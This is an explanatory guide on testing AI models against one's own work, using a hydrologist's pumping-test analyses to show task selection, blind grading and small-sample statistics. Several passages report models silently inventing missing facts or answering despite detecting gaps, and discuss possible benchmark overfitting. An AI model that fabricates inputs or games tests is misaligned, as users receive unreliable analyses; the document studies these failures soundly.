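Users sometimes see less improvement than published scores suggest. Valentine described this happening at his own company in *On Recent AI Model Progress* (March 2025). The company uses language models to find security flaws in large software projects, and switching to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 immediately improved its product. He then tried nearly every major new model, but two later versions of Claude brought minor gains and OpenAI's reasoning models brought none. Founders of companies in other industries told him about similar experiences.

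Valentine relied on his company's internal benchmarks as well as his own impression. He considered several explanations for the mismatch. Developers might have trained their models on the answers to public tests. The tests might also resemble exams, with short, self-contained questions, while his product had to search a large project and work out what the project's security depended on. The models might also have learned to sound clever. When he told them to report only flaws that an attacker could exploit in practice, they kept listing theoretical ones.

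Replies to *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, questioned the first explanation. One reader pointed out that the search company Kagi tested models on unpublished questions and got a ranking similar to those of public tests. A Google DeepMind employee described the company's precautions against contamination, but also wrote that it works to raise its scores on well-known benchmarks and that some overfitting is likely. The employee thought most benchmarks no longer predicted usefulness reasonably well.

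A reader who ran evaluations at OpenAI thought that recent progress was real but narrow, with large gains in mathematics and tightly specified coding but weaker public evidence of gains in less well-defined work. Others suspected that the company's software suited older models and limited the newer ones. Another security specialist had seen the same pattern but could not tell whether the models or the instructions caused it. The harness's large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores makes the second possibility plausible.

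Valentine was probably right about his own product, but he also concluded that the reported gains did not reflect economic usefulness or generality. Someone at a market research firm replied that, in about six months, AI there had gone from the subject of a one-hour training session to a tool that could automate roughly half the work. Both accounts could be accurate, since they concern different jobs.

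After Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, a reader asked Valentine whether he still saw so little progress. Someone who appears to be Valentine replied "Completely different" and called the flaws that OpenAI's latest coding models were finding "crazy". *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, April 2026) reports a test by the same company in which Claude Opus 4.6 found up to 28.5% of 435 known flaws. Walker considered this impressive compared with human review, but the model also raised many false alarms and gave inconsistent results. The company sells a more elaborate system, so it has an interest in showing that a model alone is not enough. Newer models have come out since the test.

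Some of this improvement probably came from direct training. Anthropic said its models' security skills began as by-products of general training, but that it assigned researchers to improve them before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Decoder's *Reasoning models like Claude Sonnet 4.5 are getting better* reports that the model found new flaws about 5% of the time on one benchmark, up from 2% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models may not have improved in Valentine's field until developers worked on it specifically.

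### How impressions go wrong

People can wrongly predict where a model will succeed if they judge a task by how hard it would be for a person. A hydrologist can judge colleagues this way fairly reliably, because someone who can derive the formula for flow to a well can almost certainly read a pumping rate from a scanned log. With a model, the hydrologist has to check the two skills separately.

Another mistake is to treat good writing as a sign of good analysis. In the brand task, graders who did not know the right answer rated the recommendations for coherence on a ten-point scale. The average was 5.9 for consultants without GPT-4, 6.9 for those with it and 7.3 for those who also had the guidance. Even among wrong recommendations, those written with GPT-4 got higher ratings. In *A Bear Case*, the blogger Thane Ruthenis writes that summaries from OpenAI's Deep Research impressed him because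 they seemed dense and intelligent, but he then decided that most of the content was poor. He also suspects that a more appealing personality can make a model seem smarter than it is. A polished report on a pumping test is therefore little evidence that the model chose the right formula.

Striking cases can also distort a person's overall impression. One programmer in METR's second trial described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Successes like that are easier to remember than small losses. Suppose a model saves the hydrologist three hours on one job but adds 15 minutes to each of 19 others. She has lost an hour and three-quarters overall, but she may remember only the job that went well. METR's trials did not test whether memory works this way, so this is only one possible explanation for the programmers' misjudgement.

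A single absurd mistake could also discourage the hydrologist from using a model that would do most of her calculations well. In Vafa and colleagues' study, BERT predicted that people would revise their expectations 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Impressions also go out of date when the model changes. Someone who gave up on AI for security work in March 2025 would have missed the later improvement. But a newer model is not always better at a given job. Valentine reported that OpenAI's o3-mini and its other recent reasoning models did worse than an older Claude model in his product's main role. So the hydrologist should note which model and version she used, and repeat a few of the same jobs when either changes.

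## Designing a small test from one's own work

The hydrologist can check her impressions with a private test, a small set of jobs from her own work that she keeps unpublished. The test estimates E, the model's success rate on her jobs in her set-up, so she doesn't have to work out how far a published score carries over to groundwater. A test of 20 jobs takes her about two days. The jobs and figures here are invented, but the formulas are standard.

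### The decision and the jobs

She begins by writing down the decision that depends on the test: "From January, should the model do the first analysis of each pumping test, if I check every one?" With a broader question, such as how good the model is at hydrology, she wouldn't know which tasks to choose or what score is high enough. If she can't name a result that would change her plans, the question is too vague or she has already made up her mind.

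She then picks the jobs by a fixed rule. Her archive lists 200 jobs in date order, so she draws a random number from 1 to 10, gets 7, and takes jobs 7, 17, 27 and so on up to 197. If she chose from memory, she would probably pick the disasters and the triumphs, and swapping a dull job for an interesting one later would bring back the same bias. The rule also keeps the mix of work roughly realistic. If a fifth of her jobs are in fractured rock, about four of the 20 should be too. She can add more of these if they worry her, but she should score them separately.

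Each job needs an outcome that she knows and nobody has published. The best evidence is a result that arrived after the original report, such as a second well that confirmed the figure or years of water levels that showed a pumping limit was safe. Her own old answer is a weaker standard because, if it is wrong, a model that gets the job right will lose marks. When a job has no known outcome, she replaces it with the next one in the archive that has one. If she has to replace more than half of the jobs, her sample represents wells that somebody monitored, which may differ from the rest of her work.

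Reports to a council often end up on its website, so the model may be able to give a result without using the files. She can check by asking for the result without supplying them, as the CL-bench researchers did with their documents. If the model gives the right figure, it has probably memorised the report or found it online, so she replaces that job with another.

### Standards written in advance

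She writes the standard for each job before she runs anything, because she might read a fluent answer and decide that whatever it left out did not matter. Four of her 20 jobs appear below. Transmissivity is how easily water passes through the full thickness of the water-bearing layer, and the storage coefficient is how much water the layer releases as the water level falls.

| Job | What the model receives | What she knows now | Fatal error |
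|---|---|---|---|
| Mill well, in sand | Drawdown table, field notebook, pumping rate, distance to the observation well | Transmissivity of 200 m² per day and storage coefficient of 0.0002, confirmed at a second well | A unit mistake that changes the result tenfold or more |
| Quarry well | Scan of the driller's handwritten log | An electronic logger recorded the times of two generator failures | Readings that are not in the log |
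| Meadow well | Site map and a drawdown curve that flattens after a day | Water chemistry later showed that the river was feeding the well | One cause stated as certain |
| Chapel well, in fractured limestone | The whole job file and the town's request for a pumping limit | The well ran dry one summer at 15 litres per second | A recommended limit of 15 litres per second or more |

On her sheet, an answer about the meadow well gets full marks if it names both a river and a leaky layer as possible causes and suggests a measurement to tell them apart. The later outcome is not the right standard here because the curve and map fit both causes equally well, so a model that simply answered "river" would be right by luck.

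To set the pass mark, she compares times. An analysis takes her 180 minutes by hand. With the model, she expects to spend 15 minutes preparing the files and 30 checking the answer, and she still has to do the job by hand if the answer is unacceptable. If p is the share of acceptable answers, the average time in minutes is

15 + 30 + 180(1 − p)

The model saves time if p is above 45/180, or 25%. That is too low for a pass mark, because the formula assumes that she catches every error. She requires at least 16 acceptable answers out of 20, at most one fatal error, no fatal error that she misses when checking, and an average saving of at least an hour. At exactly 16 out of 20, a job would take 81 minutes, saving her 99.

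### Running the jobs

The hydrologist runs the test in the product she would use for real work, with the same subscription, model, effort setting and tools, because these details can affect the result. Willison (2026), a programmer who has every new model draw a pelican riding a bicycle, got his best picture from Claude Fable 5.2 at its second-highest effort setting. At the highest, the model used 128,000 tokens and returned no picture. He also noted in September that the free versions of Claude and ChatGPT ran different models from the companies' best ones, so a colleague's free account would not be a fair substitute for her paid one. She writes these details and the date on the grading sheet.

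She should give the model the files as messy as they were when they reached her. If she retypes the driller's log, she has already done the hardest part of the quarry job. She should also write her instructions as she would on an ordinary day. If she revises a prompt until one job comes out right, she needs to restart the test with the new prompt on jobs she did not use to improve it.

She starts a new conversation for each job. Some chat products keep notes from earlier conversations, so she turns this memory off for the test, or at least never discusses the right answers in the same account.

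She runs every job twice. Only the first answer counts towards the 16, because she would normally run a live job once. The second shows how much the answer varies by chance. If the two transmissivities for the mill well are 200 and 340, then even if the first one passes, she has learned that the answer can change a lot between runs.

### Grading and checking time

Graders should not know where an answer came from. A colleague of the grader originally did five of the 20 jobs, and his old analyses give her a human standard for comparison. He puts the model's answers and his own into the same plain layout, removes greetings and signatures, and labels each answer with a random code. She writes down her guess at the source of each one. If nearly all her guesses about these five jobs are right, she could still recognize the sources, and she should be suspicious of a small difference between the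 model's scores and her colleague's.

This is her sheet for one answer to the mill well job:

| Item | Standard written beforehand | Answer K7 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmissivity | 180 to 220 m² per day | 203, pass |
| Storage coefficient | 0.00015 to 0.00025 | 0.0002, pass |
| Method | Names the formula and its assumption that the layer is sealed | Pass |
| Earlier trend | Notes that the water level was already falling before the test | Missing, fail |
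| Fatal error | Unit mistake of tenfold or more | None |
| Correction needed | Acceptable if under 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Result | | Acceptable |

Checking an answer takes much longer on a live job, where there is no known outcome to compare it with. She therefore checks the answers to her colleague's five jobs as she would in real use, before he shows her the outcomes. For each job, she records how many minutes the check took and whether she would have signed the analysis. A wrong answer that she would have signed is more worrying than one she rejected at once.

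She then replaces her 30-minute estimate in the formula with the measured time. If checking takes 90 minutes, a model with 16 acceptable answers saves only 39 minutes a job and fails her test, even though its analyses are good. Long checks are common with complex work. The experts who graded GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, needed over an hour per question, according to One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*.

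### Three variations

The 20 jobs test the model on the files as she received them. To check whether it is working from those files, she makes three small changes, one at a time, to each of four jobs whose files are easy to edit. She scores these 12 answers separately because they are not a sample of her ordinary work.

For the mill well, a standard method plots drawdown against the logarithm of time and fits a straight line:

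T = 2.303Q / (4πΔs)

S = 2.25Tt₀ / r²

T is transmissivity, S is the storage coefficient and Q is the pumping rate. Δs is how much the drawdown grows for each tenfold increase in time, t₀ is the time when the line crosses zero drawdown, and r is the distance to the observation well. The pump ran at 12 litres per second, or 1,036.8 m³ per day, and Δs is 0.95 m, so T is 200 m² per day. With a t₀ of 0.0016 days and an r of 60 m, S is 0.0002.

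She reduces every drawdown by a fifth and changes nothing else. Δs falls to 0.76 m, so T should rise to 250 m² per day and S to 0.00025. A model that still answers 200 did not calculate the result from the new table. She should choose a change whose effect she can work out exactly, or she will introduce errors into her answer key.

She removes a needed fact, the distance r to the observation well. The model can still calculate T, but it can only give S as 0.72/r². She also has to delete the distance from the site map and the field notes. Otherwise a careful model could find it there, and the task would test reading instead.

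*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses to such problems into five types and scores them. The hydrologist can use the same scale.

| Response | Score | Example for the mill well |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the fact | 1.0 | Asks how far away the observation well is |
| Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 | Gives S as 0.72/r² |
| Declines to answer | 0.3 | Says that it cannot calculate S |
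| States an assumption | −0.3 | Assumes 50 m and gives 0.00029 |
| Invents the fact silently | −1.0 | Gives 0.00029 without mentioning a distance |

She may want to change the order, because a conditional answer is as useful to her as a question if she has the distance available, and more useful if the model works overnight with nobody there to reply.

This variation tests how a model handles missing facts, which it can do badly even if it scores high on complete problems. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers to complete problems. Its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score for handling missing facts fell from 22.8 to 8.7. Training that also rewarded it for asking questions or giving conditional answers raised the missing-fact score to 51.7, with a GSM8K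 score of 91.5%. The model is small, and the researchers trained and tested it on the same five types of response, so the exact gain may not carry over to other tests.

Some models notice that a problem lacks a needed fact and answer anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that models that solved most complete problems declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of the incomplete ones. The lowest figure comes from a fairly small open model, so a leading product may do better. After extra training, another open model noticed the missing fact in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. The hydrologist should therefore grade the model's conclusion, because someone who reads only the final figure won't see a doubt that the model raised halfway through and then dropped.

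**Adding a false premise.** She changes her instructions to say that the neighbour's well was off throughout the test, although the field notebook shows that it started up on the second afternoon. A good answer from the model would point out the conflict and either ask about it or use only the readings from before the well started. The files must contain the contradicting evidence, because otherwise no reader could find the mistake.

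A model that objected to everything would do well on the last two variations, so she should also look for false alarms in the unaltered jobs. Tong and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained Qwen3-8B mainly to say that it did not know, and the model reached only 88.0% on GSM8K.

The whole test takes about 14 and a half hours. That allows 15 minutes to prepare each job and 30 minutes to fully check each of the ten answers to her colleague's jobs (five from the model and five from him). It also allows ten minutes for each of the other 15 first answers, three for each second run and five for each variation. A second product would add roughly another day. If grading takes much longer than planned, she should limit each task to a smaller piece of the job before she reduces the number of tasks.

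### What informal tests can reveal

Several people who write about AI have published tests of their own. They are quicker than the hydrologist's, and each answers a different question.

In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor, compares choosing a model to hiring an employee. He uses playful prompts, such as asking for a picture of an otter on a plane, to get a feel for a model's style and tendencies. He says this can be enough for an individual, but it relies on feelings, and the answers vary too much for a fair comparison. For organisations, he recommends realistic tasks, repeated runs and expert graders, much like the hydrologist's procedure.

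Mollick also tests judgement on questions with no agreed answer. He asked several models to rate a business idea, guacamole delivery by drone, from 1 to 10, and repeated the question ten times with each. Each model was fairly consistent, but their ratings differed widely, and all rated the idea higher than Mollick, who would have given it 2 at most. The hydrologist could ask a model to rate the safety of a proposed pumping limit ten times. If it always rates limits three points safer than she does, its advice will keep pushing her towards higher limits. The ratings cannot show whether she or the model is right, because a model can be consistently wrong.

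Carlini's *My benchmark for large language models* (2024) describes nearly 100 tests taken from his own conversations with models, such as rewriting a Python function in C, a faster language. A program runs most of the code the models write and checks what it does, so he can easily repeat the whole set on each new model. ezyang (2025), a blogger, treats this as proof that programmers can keep personal benchmarks and post the results when a new model comes out. The hydrologist can copy part of the method, since a spreadsheet can check whether a transmissivity falls between 180 and 220, though it can't grade an answer about the well in her meadow.

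A test drawn from past conversations also leaves out work that its owner never thought to give a model. Carlini does not mind if a model has memorised an answer, because he only wants the right one. That makes sense for programming questions that many people ask, but the hydrologist's next well will be new, so a memorised answer about an old one won't help her.

Willison's pelican test is a joke that worked surprisingly well. The model has to draw a pelican in SVG, a picture format made of code, and for about a year and a half the models that drew better pelicans were generally more useful. That pattern failed in April 2026, when Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on my laptop drew me a better pelican than Claude Opus*, preferred the drawing from a compressed model on his own computer to the one from Claude Opus 4.7, though he very much doubted that the smaller model was more useful. The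 test can show whether a model draws well in code, but its connection to other work was only ever a correlation, like those between published benchmarks, and could fail without warning.

Developers can also train models specifically to do well on a famous test. Willison (2025) argued in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that developers who did this would get caught, because he would try other animals on other vehicles. Castillo (2026) ran that check for about $80 in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* He had seven models draw each combination of eight animals and six vehicles three times, and another model scored the 1,008 pictures. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations, and no model drew it significantly better than that model's other pictures would predict.

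Castillo's estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, so he could have missed a small advantage. His method also cannot detect whether a model was trained on drawings in general, which he says Google does openly. Similarly, changing the numbers in the hydrologist's jobs can show that a model memorised a particular job, but not that it was trained on pumping tests in general. She need not worry about such general training, since it would also help the model with her future jobs.

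### Finding existing questions close to the work

Before writing tasks, it is worth checking whether someone has already tested something similar. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool for searching about 70,000 questions from more than 20 sets of benchmarks. The user describes a task in ordinary words. A language model then writes three example questions, the software finds existing questions with similar meanings, and the model removes those clearly off the subject. A search takes about five seconds.

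The hydrologist could type "estimating transmissivity from a pumping test" and read the first 20 results. She should expect to discard many of them because her query is about a specific application. An automatic judge rated about 89% of results at least partly relevant for broad topics such as law, but only 56% for specific applications.

If a search of benchmarks turns up few questions relevant to a task, that suggests high scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a model will do the task. Diddee and colleagues found large gaps between closely related tasks. When they searched for questions on writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were fully relevant, compared with 10% for the language Go. A high "coding" score could therefore be almost no evidence of a model's ability to write Go.

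Questions on the relevant subject can still be misleading. Some models that ranked near the top on a multiple-choice test about Hinduism ranked near the bottom on passage-completion questions about the same religion. So the hydrologist should consider a question's task as well as its subject. The search is best for finding gaps and borrowing ideas for tasks, because the questions are public and models may have trained on them.

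Her field has at least one benchmark. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces 4,000 multiple-choice questions in nine branches of water science and engineering. A low score on these questions would be a reason to doubt a model's basic knowledge.

A result closer to her daily work comes from oil and gas engineering. In *Subsurface Model Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra read the raw input file of an underground reservoir simulation, without any tools to display it, and correctly answered every question about the rock layers, fluids and wells. It did not assume that wells in the same layer were connected, a mistake that would matter in groundwater too. This is a good reason for her to include some large data files in her test. However, a simulation file is complete and consistent, and a driller's log may not be, so she still has reason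 to include the log as well.

### Confidential files and leaked answers

Past jobs belong partly to clients, so the hydrologist has to check her contracts and the product's terms before she uploads anything. Removing names is rarely enough, because the coordinates of a town's only well identify the town. A pumping-test analysis depends on the distances between wells and on elapsed time, so she can move every coordinate by the same amount and every date by the same number of whole years without changing the answer. Using whole years keeps the irrigation season in the right months. If she cannot disguise a job, she leaves it out and notes what kind it was, because a test without any contaminated sites, for example, can't support a decision to use the model on them.

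The test can also leak, because a chatbot's owner may train later models on customers' conversations, depending on the plan and settings. She should switch off training on her chats where she can, and keep the outcomes and grading sheets out of the chat. Telling the chatbot that the right answer was 200 would put the question and its answer in the same log.

She can also hold some jobs back. Willison keeps secret backup tests, and when the laptop model's pelican made him slightly suspicious that the model had been specially trained on pelicans, he used one of them, a flamingo on a unicycle. The same model won again, which made special training less likely. The hydrologist can prepare five extra jobs and run them only when a new model arrives. If that model does far better on the old jobs than on the new ones, it may have seen the old ones before.

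### Tests that models outgrow

A private test can become too easy within months. In *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, James describes a game he wrote in which the player explores ten rooms by typing commands and must find three keys. The hardest puzzle is a crank that turns a room two doors away. He began testing models on the game in April 2026 and expected them to fail it for a good while. Claude Fable 5 later worked out the crank in two of three attempts but never finished the game. Four months after he started, Claude Opus 5 finished it in 76 turns, compared with 48 for a perfect game.

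James checked that no hints had leaked to the model. It also made several wrong guesses before it solved the puzzles, which suggests it did not already know the solution. But during those months he had added a map to the harness, a record of cause and effect, and a step that made the model state and revise its hypotheses, and he made further adjustments the night before the successful run. So the result shows what Opus 5 could do with the final harness, but not how much of the progress came from the model. Rerunning an older model with that harness would have helped separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

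He has retired the game because he wanted a problem that models could not solve. The hydrologist has a different purpose, so her test is still useful after a model passes all 20 jobs. She has her answer, and she can rerun the test to check that a later version has not become worse. It will no longer help her choose between two models that both pass.

She needs harder tasks for that. Mollick, quoted in Willison (2024), suggests keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that models can almost do and trying them again whenever a new model comes out. Hers might start with the clerk's question about the east well. She should keep these tasks separate from the 20 because she chose them for their difficulty, and including them would make the model look worse at her ordinary work than it is.

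### When the user cannot judge the answers

The town clerk could not grade a pumping-test analysis himself. Mollick, quoted in Willison (2024), has observed that AI is often most useful to people who are expert enough to spot its mistakes. The simplest way for the clerk to run a test is to pay a hydrologist for a few hours to choose finished jobs and write the standards. He can then check whether a figure falls within the accepted range, but she would still have to grade the written judgements.

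He can also test the model on variations of the problem. Once a hydrologist has told him that reducing every drawdown by a fifth should raise the transmissivity by a quarter, he can check whether the model's answer rises by that much. He can also delete the distance and check whether the model's reply includes a request for it. These checks can show him that a model is unreliable, but a model that passes them could still have used the wrong formula every time.

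A second model is a weak substitute for an expert. It may catch an arithmetic error, but it could have learned the same mistaken rule as the first, and it could accept a wrong answer with a confident explanation as easily as the clerk does. If he cannot get an expert to set standards for the test, he probably cannot get one to check the answers he gets in actual use either, and he should not use those answers to set a pumping limit.

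## What the result of a small test shows

Suppose the hydrologist grades her private test and finds 15 acceptable answers out of 20, one short of her pass mark. The model scored 75%, but E, its success rate on her work in general, could be well above or below that. A different draw of 20 jobs would have included easier or harder ones and produced another score.

### The range around 15 passes

The standard error formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives 9.7 points here, so the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. The formula works well for thousands of questions but badly for 20. With 19 passes, the interval extends beyond 100%, and with 20 passes its width is zero, which would imply that the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 tests with known success rates to see how often such intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100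 questions, the 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for k passes in n tasks is

(k + z²/2 ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 15 passes in 20, the top of the fraction is 16.92 ± 4.25 and the bottom is 23.84, so the interval runs from about 53% to 89%.

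Although this range is wide, she can still use it to judge whether the model would save her time. By her earlier formula, it does if its success rate is above 25%, provided that she catches every error. The whole range is above 25%, and the model would save her about 51 minutes a job at 53% and about 115 minutes at 89%.

Her pass mark of 16 is a stricter test, and chance affects who passes it:

| True success rate | Chance of at least 16 passes in 20 |
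|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

Most weak models fall below the mark, but a model that gets 80% of jobs right also falls below it more than a third of the time. If she thinks a score of 15 is too close to call, she can decide now to run 20 more jobs and judge all 40 together. She should not add jobs one at a time and stop when the total looks good, because almost any model has a lucky stretch.

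Results for smaller groups within the test show very little. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for pass rates, based on simulated tests of fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software doesn't report statistics for fewer than 15 items. If the model passed one of her four fractured-rock jobs, the interval for those jobs would run from 5% to 70%. That range is too wide to give her a usable success rate, though the result would be a reason to look more closely at fractured rock.

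### Errors that never appeared

A perfect score has limits too. If the model passes all 20 jobs, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

A model that failed 14% of the time would complete 20 jobs without a failure in about one of every 20 such tests. The same formula applies to fatal errors alone, and after n jobs without one, the upper limit on their rate is roughly 3/n. To show that fatal errors affect fewer than 1% of jobs, she would need 299 jobs without one. Her rule allowed one fatal error in 20 jobs, a result compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 24%.

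Sharma and colleagues report this kind of uncertainty for their tests in obscure programming languages. Even when an agent solved all 80 problems, the lower end of their interval was 95.4%.

Small tests are much better at finding common faults:

| Share of jobs with the fault | Chance that it appears in 20 jobs | Expected cases in the next 200 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 40 |
| 10% | 88% | 20 |
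| 5% | 64% | 10 |
| 1% | 18% | 2 |

A small test will almost certainly show her if the model regularly ignores the field notebook, but it probably won't reveal an error the model makes once in 100 jobs, such as confusing litres with cubic metres. A clean result is therefore no reason to drop a unit check that takes two minutes.

### Two models on the same jobs

Suppose she runs a second product on the same 20 jobs and it passes 10. The first model solved six jobs that the second missed, and missed one that the second solved. On the other 13 they had the same result, so those jobs cannot show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the seven disagreements would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, is

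p = 2 × (1 + 7) / 2⁷ = 0.125

This calculation is the sign test. Researchers conventionally require p below 0.05 before they call a difference established, so a 25-point lead on 20 jobs is not enough. Arawjo prefers a less cautious variant, McNemar's mid-p test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, but it still gives p = 0.07. A split of eight to one would have been enough, with p = 0.039 on the sign test.

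She can still choose the first model if the two cost the same, since it is more likely to be the better one. The p-value matters more if switching would mean a new contract or a month of rewriting scripts.

For smaller differences she would need far more jobs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of telling a model with an 80% success rate from one with 90%, when each model gets its own set of tasks, the number of tasks per model is

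n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196

Her 20 jobs took about two days, so 200 would take about a month of working days for one model.

The test needs fewer tasks if both models do the same ones, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and so affects the difference less. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference on one task is about p(1 − p), where p is one model's success rate. If p is 85%, the variance is 0.1275, and the same formula gives about 100 shared tasks. If p is 75%, her 20 jobs can reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more.

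### Repeated runs and related jobs

Running the same jobs again is much cheaper than preparing new ones, but it adds less information. A model that fails the quarry job once will probably fail it again, because the handwriting is just as bad the second time. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-task correlation ρ, which is 1 if every run of a task has the same result and 0 if knowing the task tells nothing about the result. For n tasks with m runs each,

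independent trials = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, 20 jobs run five times each give as much information as 100/3.4, or about 29, independent trials. More runs of the same jobs could never raise that above 20/0.6, or about 33. If the model passed 75 of the 100 runs, treating them as 100 separate jobs would give an interval of 66% to 82%. With 29 trials, the interval is about 57% to 87%, only slightly narrower than the one from a single run of each job.

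A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and measured correlations from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed or failed a problem on all five runs about 80% of the time. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's interval by 14%. The models ran at a setting that makes answers fairly uniform, so repetition may help more in other set-ups. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found correlations as low as 0.30 when GPT-4o attempted the hardest level of a benchmark that requires many steps and tools. At 0.30, running each of 20 jobs five times would give about as much information as 45 independent trials.

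Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models. Both models attempt the same jobs, so the difficulty of each job largely cancels out when their scores are compared. More of the remaining variation is run-to-run chance, which averaging reduces. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 programming tasks, the gap between two models must be about 8 points to be significant with one run per task, but only 2 to 4 points after averaging many runs. If the hydrologist wants to choose between two products, her second runs are worth grading in full.

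New jobs can also overlap with old ones. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied benchmarks that draw several tasks from the same source. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. The loss of information was much larger for a set of 100 school mathematics problems with ten versions each of ten originals. Ordinary 95% intervals for that set contained the model's true score only 51% of the time.

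If five of the hydrologist's 20 jobs came from each of four well fields, they would count as fewer than 20 independent jobs. Her 12 altered jobs, three versions each of four originals, overlap even more. With the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu measured between versions of a mathematics problem, they would count as about five independent jobs. The true number is probably higher because her versions differ more from each other than Qiu's did.

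She could enlarge the test by having a language model grade extra answers, but the model's errors would affect the result. Arawjo found that statistics run directly on such grades can show differences that do not exist, even when the model usually agrees with human graders. His software corrects the grades using a random sample that people have also marked, and it requires at least 50 answers, at least 15 of them marked by people. With a moderately good model as grader, the correction makes each human mark as informative as about one and a half human marks alone. Having the same model grade an answer repeatedly adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten verdicts on the same answer were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

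### Adding the benchmark score

With so few jobs, it is tempting to add what the published benchmarks say. A standard Bayesian calculation treats the benchmark score b as if it came from w extra jobs in the hydrologist's own test:

estimate = (wb + k) / (w + n)

Suppose a model with a benchmark score of 80% passes only 9 of her 20 jobs. Her test alone gives an estimate of 45%. If she counts the benchmark as ten jobs, she adds eight passes and two failures, and the estimate is 17/30, or 57%. If she counts it as two jobs, the estimate is 10.6/22, or 48%. Each estimate has a standard deviation of about 10 points.

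The weight w is not the number of questions in the benchmark. Using GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would give an estimate of 77% and make her own test almost irrelevant. That would be right only if pumping tests were questions of the same kind, with no change of subject, task or set-up. The weight expresses how far she believes the score carries over. If s is the typical gap she expects between a benchmark score and the success rate on her work, then

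w = b(1 − b)/s² − 1

If the score is 80%, a weight of ten means she expects a gap of about 12 points, and a weight of two means she expects about 23 points. If she expects her jobs to be harder than the benchmark, she should also lower b. If b is 60% and the weight is ten, the estimate is 50%.

The case for giving results on hard expert problems a low weight is stronger. Models with nearly equal scores on GPQA Diamond had very different scores on GDPval's office tasks. Even when benchmarks rank models similarly, the rankings don't show how often a model will succeed at her work.

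Her test is also evidence about how much weight to give the benchmark. If the 80% carried over in full, the chance of nine or fewer passes would be about 0.06%, so she should doubt that the benchmark predicts much about her jobs. She should not give it more weight to preserve the estimate.

*Don't Pass@k* (2025) supports reusing earlier evidence in this way when there is good reason to. Bowyer and colleagues are more wary, because people rarely have reliable information for choosing the starting assumption, and an arbitrary choice biases the result. Their own intervals start by assuming that every success rate is equally likely. The hydrologist can run the calculation with weights of zero, two and ten. If all three lead to the same decision, the choice of weight doesn't matter. Otherwise, she needs to test the model on more of her own jobs.

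### From a success rate to a decision

A success rate of 75% could be excellent for drafting graphs and reckless for setting a pumping limit. The difference lies in what a missed error costs and how likely she is to catch it. Let q be the share of wrong analyses, d the chance that she notices a wrong one, and c the later cost of one she misses, in minutes of work. With 15 minutes to prepare a job, 30 to check it and 180 to redo it by hand,

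average cost = 15 + 30 + 180qd + cq(1 − d)

She should use the model if this is below the 180 minutes a job takes her without it. The table shows how the answer depends on her checking when q = 25%. The last column gives the time lost per missed error at which the model stops being worthwhile.

| Errors she notices | Her time per job (minutes) | Jobs with a missed error | Break-even cost of a missed error |
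|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | 0% | None |
| 90% | 85.5 | 2.5% | 63 hours |
| 70% | 76.5 | 7.5% | 23 hours |
| 50% | 67.5 | 12.5% | 15 hours |

Her time per job falls as her checking gets worse, because she redoes fewer jobs. Someone who measured only hours worked would conclude that careless checking was more productive. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes the break-even cost for this reason, and also subtracts the errors people make without the model. If she would have let through errors in 1% of jobs anyway, the extra error rate in the second row is 1.5%, and the break-even cost rises to 105 hours.

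A mislabelled graph takes far less than 63 hours to fix. The harm from a pumping limit that dries out a town's well could far outweigh 63 hours of work, so she should make that decision herself or add a separate check. Her test also leaves the break-even point uncertain. If she notices 90% of errors, it is about 21 hours at the bottom of the Wilson interval and about 178 at the top.

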